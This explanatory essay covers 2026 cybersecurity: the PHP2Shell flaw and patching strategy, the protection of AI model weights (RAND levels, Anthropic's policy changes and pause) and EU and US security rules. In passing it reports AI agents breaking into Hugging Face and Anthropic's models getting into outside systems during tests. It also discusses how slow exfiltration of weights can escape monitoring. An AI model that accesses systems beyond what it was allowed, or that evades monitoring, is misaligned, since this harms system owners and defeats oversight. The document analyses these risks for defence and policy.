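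Public bodies did the same. The Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre all had websites offline that day. The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline, and a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that this was to protect data (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*).

Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. A simple condition helps to judge the shutdowns:

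**closing a site is worthwhile if chance of a break-in before patching × loss from a break-in > cost of closing**

Suppose a council estimates a 2% chance of a break-in during the hours it needs to install the fix, and a loss of £1 million if someone copies residents' records. The expected loss is then £20,000. Closing for a day would cost far less than that for a site that mostly publishes bin collection days, but a large online shop might lose more in sales. On 21 October, nobody could estimate the chance of a break-in well, but Calif's video had shown that the attack worked, and Cloudflare was already reporting attempts. Closing was a sensible precaution for sites that held personal data and could tolerate a day offline, even though the widespread break-ins people feared did not happen that week.

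### What the attackers achieved

By the morning of 26 October, decoys and sensors run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that 171 of those addresses had moved beyond probing to sending programs for the targets to run. The busiest hour so far was that morning.

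Far fewer attacks worked. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 break-ins on deliberately vulnerable decoys. Karimi had set up each decoy to handle requests in a single process, which makes the attack easier, so the result proves that attackers had working code but not that it worked on typical servers. As of that afternoon, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

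The attackers' main obstacle was that the flaws were hard to exploit. Sanabria found that the publicly available attack programs did not appear to work. But the head of Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits PHP, described the firm's unpublished attack as "production-grade", meaning that it works against ordinary server settings under load. If a private firm could build such an attack within days or weeks, criminals may eventually do so too. The lack of reported victims so soon after the event is weak evidence that there were none.

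Users remained at risk after installing the emergency update. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the fix, and 27 days later, on 19 November, PHP was still preparing a repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The update that followed repaired seven critical flaws, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Even companies that had patched within hours in October had therefore been partly unprotected for four weeks. Another flaw, phpAfterShell, followed four days after the update. It reopened PHP2Shell's line of attack if PHP was interrupted while overwriting a visitor's stored session (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

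One would expect a run of follow-up flaws like this when many researchers use capable models to examine the same old code at once. Each repair also draws their attention to the surrounding code.

### Twice the flaws, the same share attacked

The PHP emergency was part of a much larger increase in recorded vulnerabilities. By mid-November, the catalogue had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), a French news report. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

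VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a growing total is a growing number:

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | under 50,000 | over 100,000 |
| Share exploited | about 1.4% | about 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws | under 700 | about 1,400 |
| Exploited flaws per day | under 2 | about 4.4 |

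Defenders therefore face at least twice as many attacked flaws as a year earlier, even though the average flaw is no more dangerous than before. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers have had only weeks to use the newest flaws and the share includes only detected attacks.

No company runs all the affected software, and one update can fix many flaws. A customer who installs Microsoft's October update does not have to do 1,400 separate jobs. For customers of large suppliers, which bundle their fixes, the workload grows more slowly than the number of flaws. It grows faster for a company with dozens of small AI tools that each release updates separately.

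### Patching everything or patching what attackers use

A company can respond by installing all fixes faster, or by concentrating on the flaws that attackers are known to use. Suppose its software had 1,000 new flaws last year and its staff could repair them all. Attackers used 1.4% of them, or 14. This year the software has 2,000 new flaws, of which attackers use 28, and the staff can still repair only 1,000. If they repair flaws in random order, they will leave about 14 of the attacked ones open. To repair all 2,000, the company would have to double its repair capacity. If it repaired only the attacked flaws, it would have 28 repairs to make.

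Official deadlines already follow this approach in part. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA began a list of flaws known to be exploited and gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent ones. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on that list after patches became available. Those figures predate the surge of 2026. Two weeks would have been far too long for PHP2Shell, since the cybersecurity agencies' advice amounted to patching at once or going offline.

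The weakness of relying on evidence is that somebody has to be attacked first, notice it and report it. If a fix already exists, the exposure for an attacked flaw becomes:

**exposure = time from first attack to public evidence + time to install the fix**

If evidence appears after five days and installation takes one, a company is exposed for six days. That is shorter than the average of about two weeks with monthly updates when attacks begin within a day of disclosure. It is longer than the three-day average with weekly updates, but a company achieves that average only if it installs every fix every week.

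Evidence of real attacks can also come too late or never. The LMDeploy flaw was not on the US list when Sysdig reported an attack within 13 hours of the main advisory. Few people run decoys for obscure AI tools, so attacks on those tools are less likely to reach any list. A published attack program is not a reliable substitute for such evidence. Sanabria cites research by the company Root Evidence suggesting that public demonstrations are a poor guide to whether criminals have a working attack.

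The sensible compromise is to patch outside the normal schedule only when the evidence justifies it. Whether a system can be reached from the internet also matters. For PHP2Shell, Sanabria advised patching websites on the public internet first and considered devices inside a closed network low risk. An organisation can apply that rule before anyone has reported an attack, provided it knows which of its devices can be reached from the internet. Prioritising patches this way also leaves time to check new releases, which companies need to do because attackers sometimes put malicious code in updates.

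VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so it benefits when companies set priorities this way. The reasoning still holds, because repairing everything at the same speed becomes more expensive as the catalogue grows, while the list of attacked flaws stays short enough for a small team to read.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

The companies that build these models argue that AI helps defenders more than this suggests. According to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI points out that frontier AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that, since the August reports came more than two months before the first recorded attack. Without those reports, criminals with a capable model might have found the flaws first, and PHP would have had no fix under way.

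The difficulty is in fixing flaws after they are found. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About 4% of the total were therefore recorded as fixed. Some of the rest may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger, so the true share is probably higher. Even if it were five times as high, about four in five flaws would remain open.

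Between 1 July and mid-October, according to Daubois, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that described no vulnerability, duplicated another report or could not be reproduced. The team still had a backlog. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, but ruling out a crash that can't be reproduced takes as long as confirming a real bug. Whittaker notes that PHP's reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large companies that depend on the language pay little towards it.

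PHP's developers also use AI, in their case a restricted OpenAI model that tests whether a reported attack works and groups reports that share a cause. This speeds up the sorting, although a person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. PHP has also hired people to handle reports and strengthen the code, and its security team has begun to settle disputes over fixes by majority. The majority rule costs almost nothing and addresses one of the two causes the foundation gives for the delay. The other, a lack of resources, takes money to fix.

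AI can write fixes, and it can also help prove that software is free of whole classes of bugs. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years of expert work to verify. A library with such a proof should need fewer emergency patches, but each proof has limits. One, for example, shows that certain single-threaded programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaws.

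Proofs are the strongest part of the defenders' case because they could reduce the number of flaws, whereas faster patching only shortens the time each flaw stays unpatched. Proofs will take longer to help with software like PHP, because decades of websites and add-ons depend on how the existing code behaves. In 2024, PHP's developers had several possible fixes but could not agree on whose software to break, and a model that wrote another fix in a minute would not have settled the disagreement.

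Many servers will remain unpatched no matter how quickly developers write a fix. PHP's October patches covered only versions 8.2 and later, but the flaws went back to version 5.4. VirusTotal, a malware analysis service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) reported an unsupported version. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. To protect those systems, their owners would have to either upgrade PHP, which can mean rewriting parts of an old website, or put the system behind a filter or on a closed network.

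## AI companies' promises to protect model weights

A late PHP fix can still protect a website from later attacks, but no fix can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. The companies behind the most capable models have therefore promised to protect the weights in advance, and to add protection as the models become more dangerous. They assumed they could build the protection before a model needed it.

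### Small files that nobody can recall

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, occupies two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, even if training it took a large data centre months. A thief who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without the filters that the developer places around its own service.

Copying also leaves the original unchanged, so the company learns of the theft only if it notices the access or the transfer. LiteLLM's users could cancel their stolen keys, but a stolen model keeps working. In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) listed the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident", separately from incidents that cause harm. These concerns apply only to companies that keep their weights private, and some developers, such as Z.ai, let anyone download theirs.

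The size of the file does give defenders one advantage. Anthropic restricts how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, as Crouse (2025) describes in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The effect is easy to estimate:

**time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave**

Copying two terabytes out of a company's network would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, which gives the company a chance to notice. But Mandiant has investigated intruders who stayed in a network for nearly 400 days, and over that long a period the theft would need less than half a megabit per second. A bandwidth limit therefore has to be combined with monitoring that can detect small, steady transfers. It also doesn't prevent an employee from carrying the data out on a drive.

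### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research institute. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, which fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The first two categories are running unauthorised code and misusing existing credentials, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did both. Others cover physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and the recruitment or coercion of staff. According to the trade news site SecurityWeek, the RAND report gives examples of real attacks. These show that the methods work, but not that anyone has used them to steal a leading model.

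The report then defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The gap between neighbouring levels can be large. At SL3, a company should withstand roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to $1 million. At SL4, it should withstand about a hundred people with a year, up to $10 million and state powers such as intercepting communications. If the easiest way to get the weights were to bribe an engineer for $3 million, the bribe would exceed the SL3 attacker's budget but not the SL4 attacker's, so a company aiming for SL4 must ensure that no engineer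 acting alone can copy the weights.

A scale based on staff and money becomes outdated when labour gets cheaper. More than 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a criminal group with that many agents might do work that RAND expected only from a much larger organisation. Agents would not give criminals a state's legal cover or spy network, so the top levels should stay accurate longer than the middle ones.

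RAND has since extended its method to the know-how behind the models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which lists 44 attack routes and proposes five separate levels for protecting that knowledge. Unlike weights, which can be kept in a few guarded places, know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of it. A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead. RAND considers the problem manageable because the measures at the lower levels are close to good industry practice. It does not tell companies which level to choose.

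### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

Anthropic's promises are the best documented, because the company publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to have matching safeguards if a model reached a certain ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

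Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The scale differs from RAND's, so ASL-3 does not mean SL3. The company activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had begun the work before any of its models required it. Anthropic's policy required the stricter standard unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

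The security part of ASL-3 was meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies. Besides the limit on outgoing data, Anthropic had earlier announced two-party controls, which make it harder for one employee to act alone by requiring a second person's agreement.

Eight days before the activation, however, Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all insiders under a state's control and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the company's reasons in its list of changes. ASL-3 addressed the danger of large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than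 from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic judged that they made little difference to the risk.

The weakness in this reasoning is that a single employee who put the weights online would give many people an unguarded model at once. With the exclusion, Anthropic no longer claimed that its standard would prevent such a theft, though this did not mean that the company would ignore one or had no defences against it.

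### The policy rewritten in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the old version, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

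The difference matters most for future models. One threshold in version 3.4 concerns AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. For such models, Anthropic recommends that developers reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 and ensure that no insider, including the chief executive, can use a model to cause catastrophic harm. These recommendations for the industry cover the insiders left out in 2025. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold consists of ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development that other AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, and several kinds of testing, but it does not include a promise to reach SL4.

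Anthropic promises to delay development in two cases. The first is if there is clear evidence that it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, in which case it must at least match them. If a competitor merely adopts one better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but need not delay. Neither case would apply in a close race with careless competitors.

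Anthropic made four more revisions by 8 July, most of them small. One narrowed its promise to show full risk reports to all regular staff. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, partly because some of the information is so sensitive, and other regular staff get a lightly edited version. Restricting access makes theft harder but can weaken oversight, because fewer people are able to object.

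OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, according to Anthropic (2026). Both have linked security to what competitors do. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended minimum security levels for the whole field, based on RAND's. Neither company had promised to protect its weights to a fixed standard regardless of its competitors. OpenAI locked away the weights of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack to contain the model rather than to prevent theft.

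### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and existing models stay on sale. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the two main reasons are to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety projects.

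Amodei denies that any security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had admitted in August to a "failure of operational security" after its models got into outside computer systems during tests, but those incidents did not involve stolen weights (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026).

A six-week pause is a large sacrifice by industry standards. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. If Anthropic led its nearest American competitor by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

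Anthropic's six-week delay is short for a security programme, but the company can extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). January is therefore a review date as well as a start date, although Anthropic will be reviewing its own work.

### When protection takes longer than the next model

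Some protections need only a change of settings, but others take longer because they need new buildings, specialised hardware and trained staff. The best public evidence on how long these take is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals and dates that the company updates over time.

One of Anthropic's promises is a research project on working under extreme security, including networks with no connection to the outside world. In May 2026, ten days before the first phase was due, the company moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on more urgent improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but it had not focused on the physical security to match.

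Anthropic's other goal is to strengthen its internal systems across a wide range of areas. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

The same roadmap calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The gap between the two timetables is:

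**time without full protection = max(0, date the protection is ready − date the model is ready)**

If such a model arrives in February 2027, it will come five months before the July target. If isolated networks take two years from May 2026, they will be ready in May 2028, 15 months after the model. Delaying the model by six weeks would shorten that gap to about 13 and a half months. To have the networks ready on time, Anthropic would have had to begin a two-year project in February 2025, three months before it activated ASL-3.

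The real gap may be smaller, because early 2027 is the earliest date that Anthropic considers plausible. Isolated networks are also only one form of protection, and the company expects to run some models in isolated environments soon. But a company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous before it starts building protections will almost certainly be late. Collecting the proof also takes too long. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

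The new model's training is due to start in January, about six months before the July target. This is less of a concern at first, because weights are worth little in the first days of training and the company can keep adding protection as they improve. Any gap in protection that remains by the end of training will matter much more.

### Honest correction or retreat

Anthropic presents the 2026 rewrite as a correction. It had expected clear thresholds, but its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. It had also hoped that governments would help with the strongest safeguards, but they moved slowly. The RAND report described SL5 as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its old promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It argues that this would have defeated the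 purpose, and that it was more honest to admit the problem before reaching those levels.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sees the rewritten policy as a retreat and concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument for safety but judges that argument itself. The roadmap's security goals are explicitly non-binding. Anthropic moved one deadline by four and a half months and then judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, even though physical security had received little attention.

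The two readings agree on more than they seem to, because Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason for the change. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The readings disagree about whether the original promise could have been kept. For protection against the most capable states, the RAND report supports Anthropic, since a company can't honestly promise what nobody knows how to build. The exclusion of insiders in May 2025 looks more like a retreat, because controls on staff access were already available and the change came days before the company had to meet the standard.

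The November delay is evidence that Anthropic will not always put speed first. No condition in its policy clearly required it to wait, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post stressed that moving so many researchers to safety work was also a sacrifice. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders little assurance about the next decision, when the company may be further behind. Anthropic has begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement the White House Accord of September 2026 also favours. These evaluators could at least check what the company reports about its security.

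### Whether strong security slows research too much

Strong security slows researchers down, because every approval or isolated network adds time to running experiments on the weights, inspecting them and moving results between machines. This affects safety researchers too, since they often study a model by examining its weights directly. Anthropic has spent much of its isolation project measuring the lost productivity, but its October update includes no figure.

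The usual reply is that a theft would cost more. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and a stolen model would hand such a state the result without the work. A simple condition compares the two losses for a company that cares only about staying ahead:

**security is worthwhile if months of progress lost < reduction in the chance of theft × months of lead**

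Suppose strict controls slow research by 10% for a year, a loss of 1.2 months of progress, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The controls are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of theft that year by more than 20 percentage points, for example from 30% to 5%. With a lead of only two months, the reduction would have to exceed 60 points. Nobody knows the real chances, but the calculation shows why close competition discourages strict controls.

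Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. If that is right, a security measure that slows research has a benefit as well as a drawback, provided that it slows safety researchers less than everyone else and that less careful competitors do not move ahead.

The condition also leaves out the people a stolen model could harm, most of whom have no connection to the company. A developer that considers only its own lead will therefore spend less on protecting its weights than the public would want.

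## Public rules on AI security and the time they take

Governments can require security that a company would not pay for on its own, but a law takes years to write and often years more to apply. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book that the American legal scholar Gary Marchant edited with colleagues. On this view, legislatures deadlock, agencies find old rules hard to revise, and courts take years over a single case, so some technologies end up under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules. An outdated rule, like an obsolete practice, can leave a company unprotected even if the company follows it exactly.

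The main objection is that broad duties go out of date slowly. A technical rule that prescribes a particular encryption method fails when someone breaks that method. An outcome rule sets the result a company must achieve and lets it choose the means. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has required anyone who handles personal data to provide security "appropriate to the risk". This duty covers an insurer's AI assistant, although few legislators probably had one in mind. *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011), a chapter in the same book, discusses rules of this general kind, so the idea is not a late reply to the pacing problem.

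With an outcome rule, though, somebody still has to decide whether a company has achieved the outcome. The EU's AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the White House Accord of September 2026 handle that decision differently.

### The AI Act's duty of "appropriate" security

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An insurer's system for pricing life or health cover is high-risk, while an assistant that finds the right claim file for a clerk probably isn't. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is mostly responsible for security. A company that only uses the system mainly has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.

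The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity throughout their lives and to resist outsiders who try to alter "their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The wording is not tied to a particular technology. It would cover GPUHammer, which researchers demonstrated the year after the EU adopted the Act, because a flipped bit in a chip's memory alters a model's outputs.

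The same article also lists particular attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. This list is more likely to become outdated. Prompt injection already fits it poorly, since a model that obeys a hidden instruction has not made a mistake in the usual sense. But the list does not limit the general duty, so it does harm only if companies treat it as a complete checklist.

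Servers and clusters get less attention. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu says that attackers can exploit the underlying computing infrastructure and that providers should take it into account "as appropriate". A recital is part of a law's preamble and guides interpretation, but it creates no duty of its own.

It is hard to measure what is "appropriate". Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that sentence does not mention cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in the security provisions and try to connect the provisions' legal terms with those of machine-learning research. They also explain that a model's output can change because of an attacker or an innocent shift in its data. This is a problem for anyone who writes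 a test, because a poor score does not show which of these happened.

### A postponement six days before the deadline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. In May 2023 the Commission had asked European standards bodies to work out the technical detail by April 2025, but they missed that date. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

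In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was so that companies would have the standards and guidelines before they had to comply. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, also names technical standards as a cause of the delay. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed to agree in April 2026 but reached an agreement in May (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

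Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as lifts. Systems on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless someone substantially modifies them. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment system that a company sells in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years.

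The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the EU has not suspended the Act and that its basic structure remains. That is correct, but it also shows the limit of the objection to the pacing problem. Although the broad duty in Article 15 did not go out of date, it could not take effect on time because it lacked the technical detail, which is the part most likely to age.

### A duty for the largest models, and a threshold

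Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect the public on a large scale. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Legislators added these duties, which were not in the 2021 proposal, during the negotiations. They have applied since 2 August 2025.

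Article 55 took effect before a standard was finished because the law lets providers show compliance in the meantime by following an approved code of practice. The code appeared in July 2025, three weeks before Article 55 applied. Its security chapter requires signatories to specify which attackers, including insiders, they intend to stop, so it describes threats rather than products.

A number decides which models the law presumes to be in this group. The presumption applies if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computing each year:

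**operations needed after n years = 10²⁵ ÷ 3ⁿ**

After two years, an equally capable model would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and would fall well below the threshold. Legislators anticipated this, so the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate a model that falls below it.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model may become outdated sooner. It excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release, so Article 55 may not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The exclusion is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part.

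### The Cyber Resilience Act's 24 hours

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. A maker must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The maker must also inform affected users. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as malicious code in an official release.

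An organisation that only runs AI software for its own use doesn't have to report attacks under this law, but it should hear of them sooner. A company that sells a device containing a model server counts as a maker. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. Since much of the AI stack is open source, a user's protection depends partly on whether a business supplies the software.

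An attack triggers the rule, whatever technique the attacker used, so this part of the rule should last. The 24-hour deadline could become too slow. LiteLLM's poisoned October release stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. Even if the company had discovered it at the moment of upload, the warning would not have been due until more than 22 hours after the release was removed. A warning within 24 hours can help other users find the malware and replace stolen keys, but it cannot be relied on to prevent the first thefts.

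Cutting the limit to six hours would not have changed that, and the warning would have contained less information. A more serious gap is that the time limit starts only when the maker becomes aware of the attack. A company that never looks for attacks on its product can go a long time without having to report one.

The Commission proposed the law in September 2022, and the EU adopted it in October 2024. The reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026. It did not have to wait for a technical standard, because a regulator can check whether a report arrived within the required number of hours without one. Most of the law's other duties apply from December 2027, and work on standards for them continues. One of these duties specifies an outcome, that products are sold with secure default settings. This requirement could have made it much harder for Ray's developers to defend a job interface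 without a login.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, whose part in later meetings SpaceX has taken. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

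1. Internal controls on models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports.

On 3 December, the companies accepted their first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the first board review by that date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

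That is 93 days from signature to auditor and 124 to minimum standards. The Accord could move this quickly because no legislature had to pass it, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The document leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

Little in the Accord can go out of date. The first layer names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This requirement describes an outcome and fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it concerns what models do to other people's systems. None of the four layers names the theft of model weights or the security of the servers that hold them.

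Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord still lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though some questions remain unanswered. The Accord got six competitors to accept common dates within months, which no statute has done. Wheeler is more convincing about what meeting those dates will prove, because a company can meet the January deadline with a standard it wrote itself and can easily pass.

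The Accord's promises may still have some legal effect. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company's earlier safety promises were deceptive, and a state could try the same argument against a signatory that ignored the Accord.

### Years and model generations

The whole-number versions of OpenAI's main model roughly show how much AI changed while governments worked on security rules. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 by September 2026.

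| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Technical standards | Applies | New GPT generations meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | April 2021 | June 2024 | Due April 2025, late | December 2027 or August 2028 | 3 by early December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Added after April 2021 | June 2024 | Code of practice, July 2025 | August 2025 | 1 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | September 2022 | October 2024 | None needed | September 2026 | 2 or 3 |
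| White House Accord | No separate date | Signed September 2026 | Companies' own, January 2027 | December 2026 to January 2027 | None by early December 2026 |

Article 15 will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to first application. Legislators took only about half of that time, until the Act came into force in August 2024. The remaining three years and four months are for companies and standards bodies to prepare. Similarly, 21 of the 48 months before reporting began under the Cyber Resilience Act came after the law was in force. A government that wants faster rules could therefore gain as much from starting work on standards earlier as from voting faster.

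The generation count could easily have been different. GPT-5 came out five days after Article 55 took effect, so the count would have doubled if the article had taken effect slightly later. Companies also choose their own version numbers, and the count leaves out intermediate releases such as GPT-5.6.

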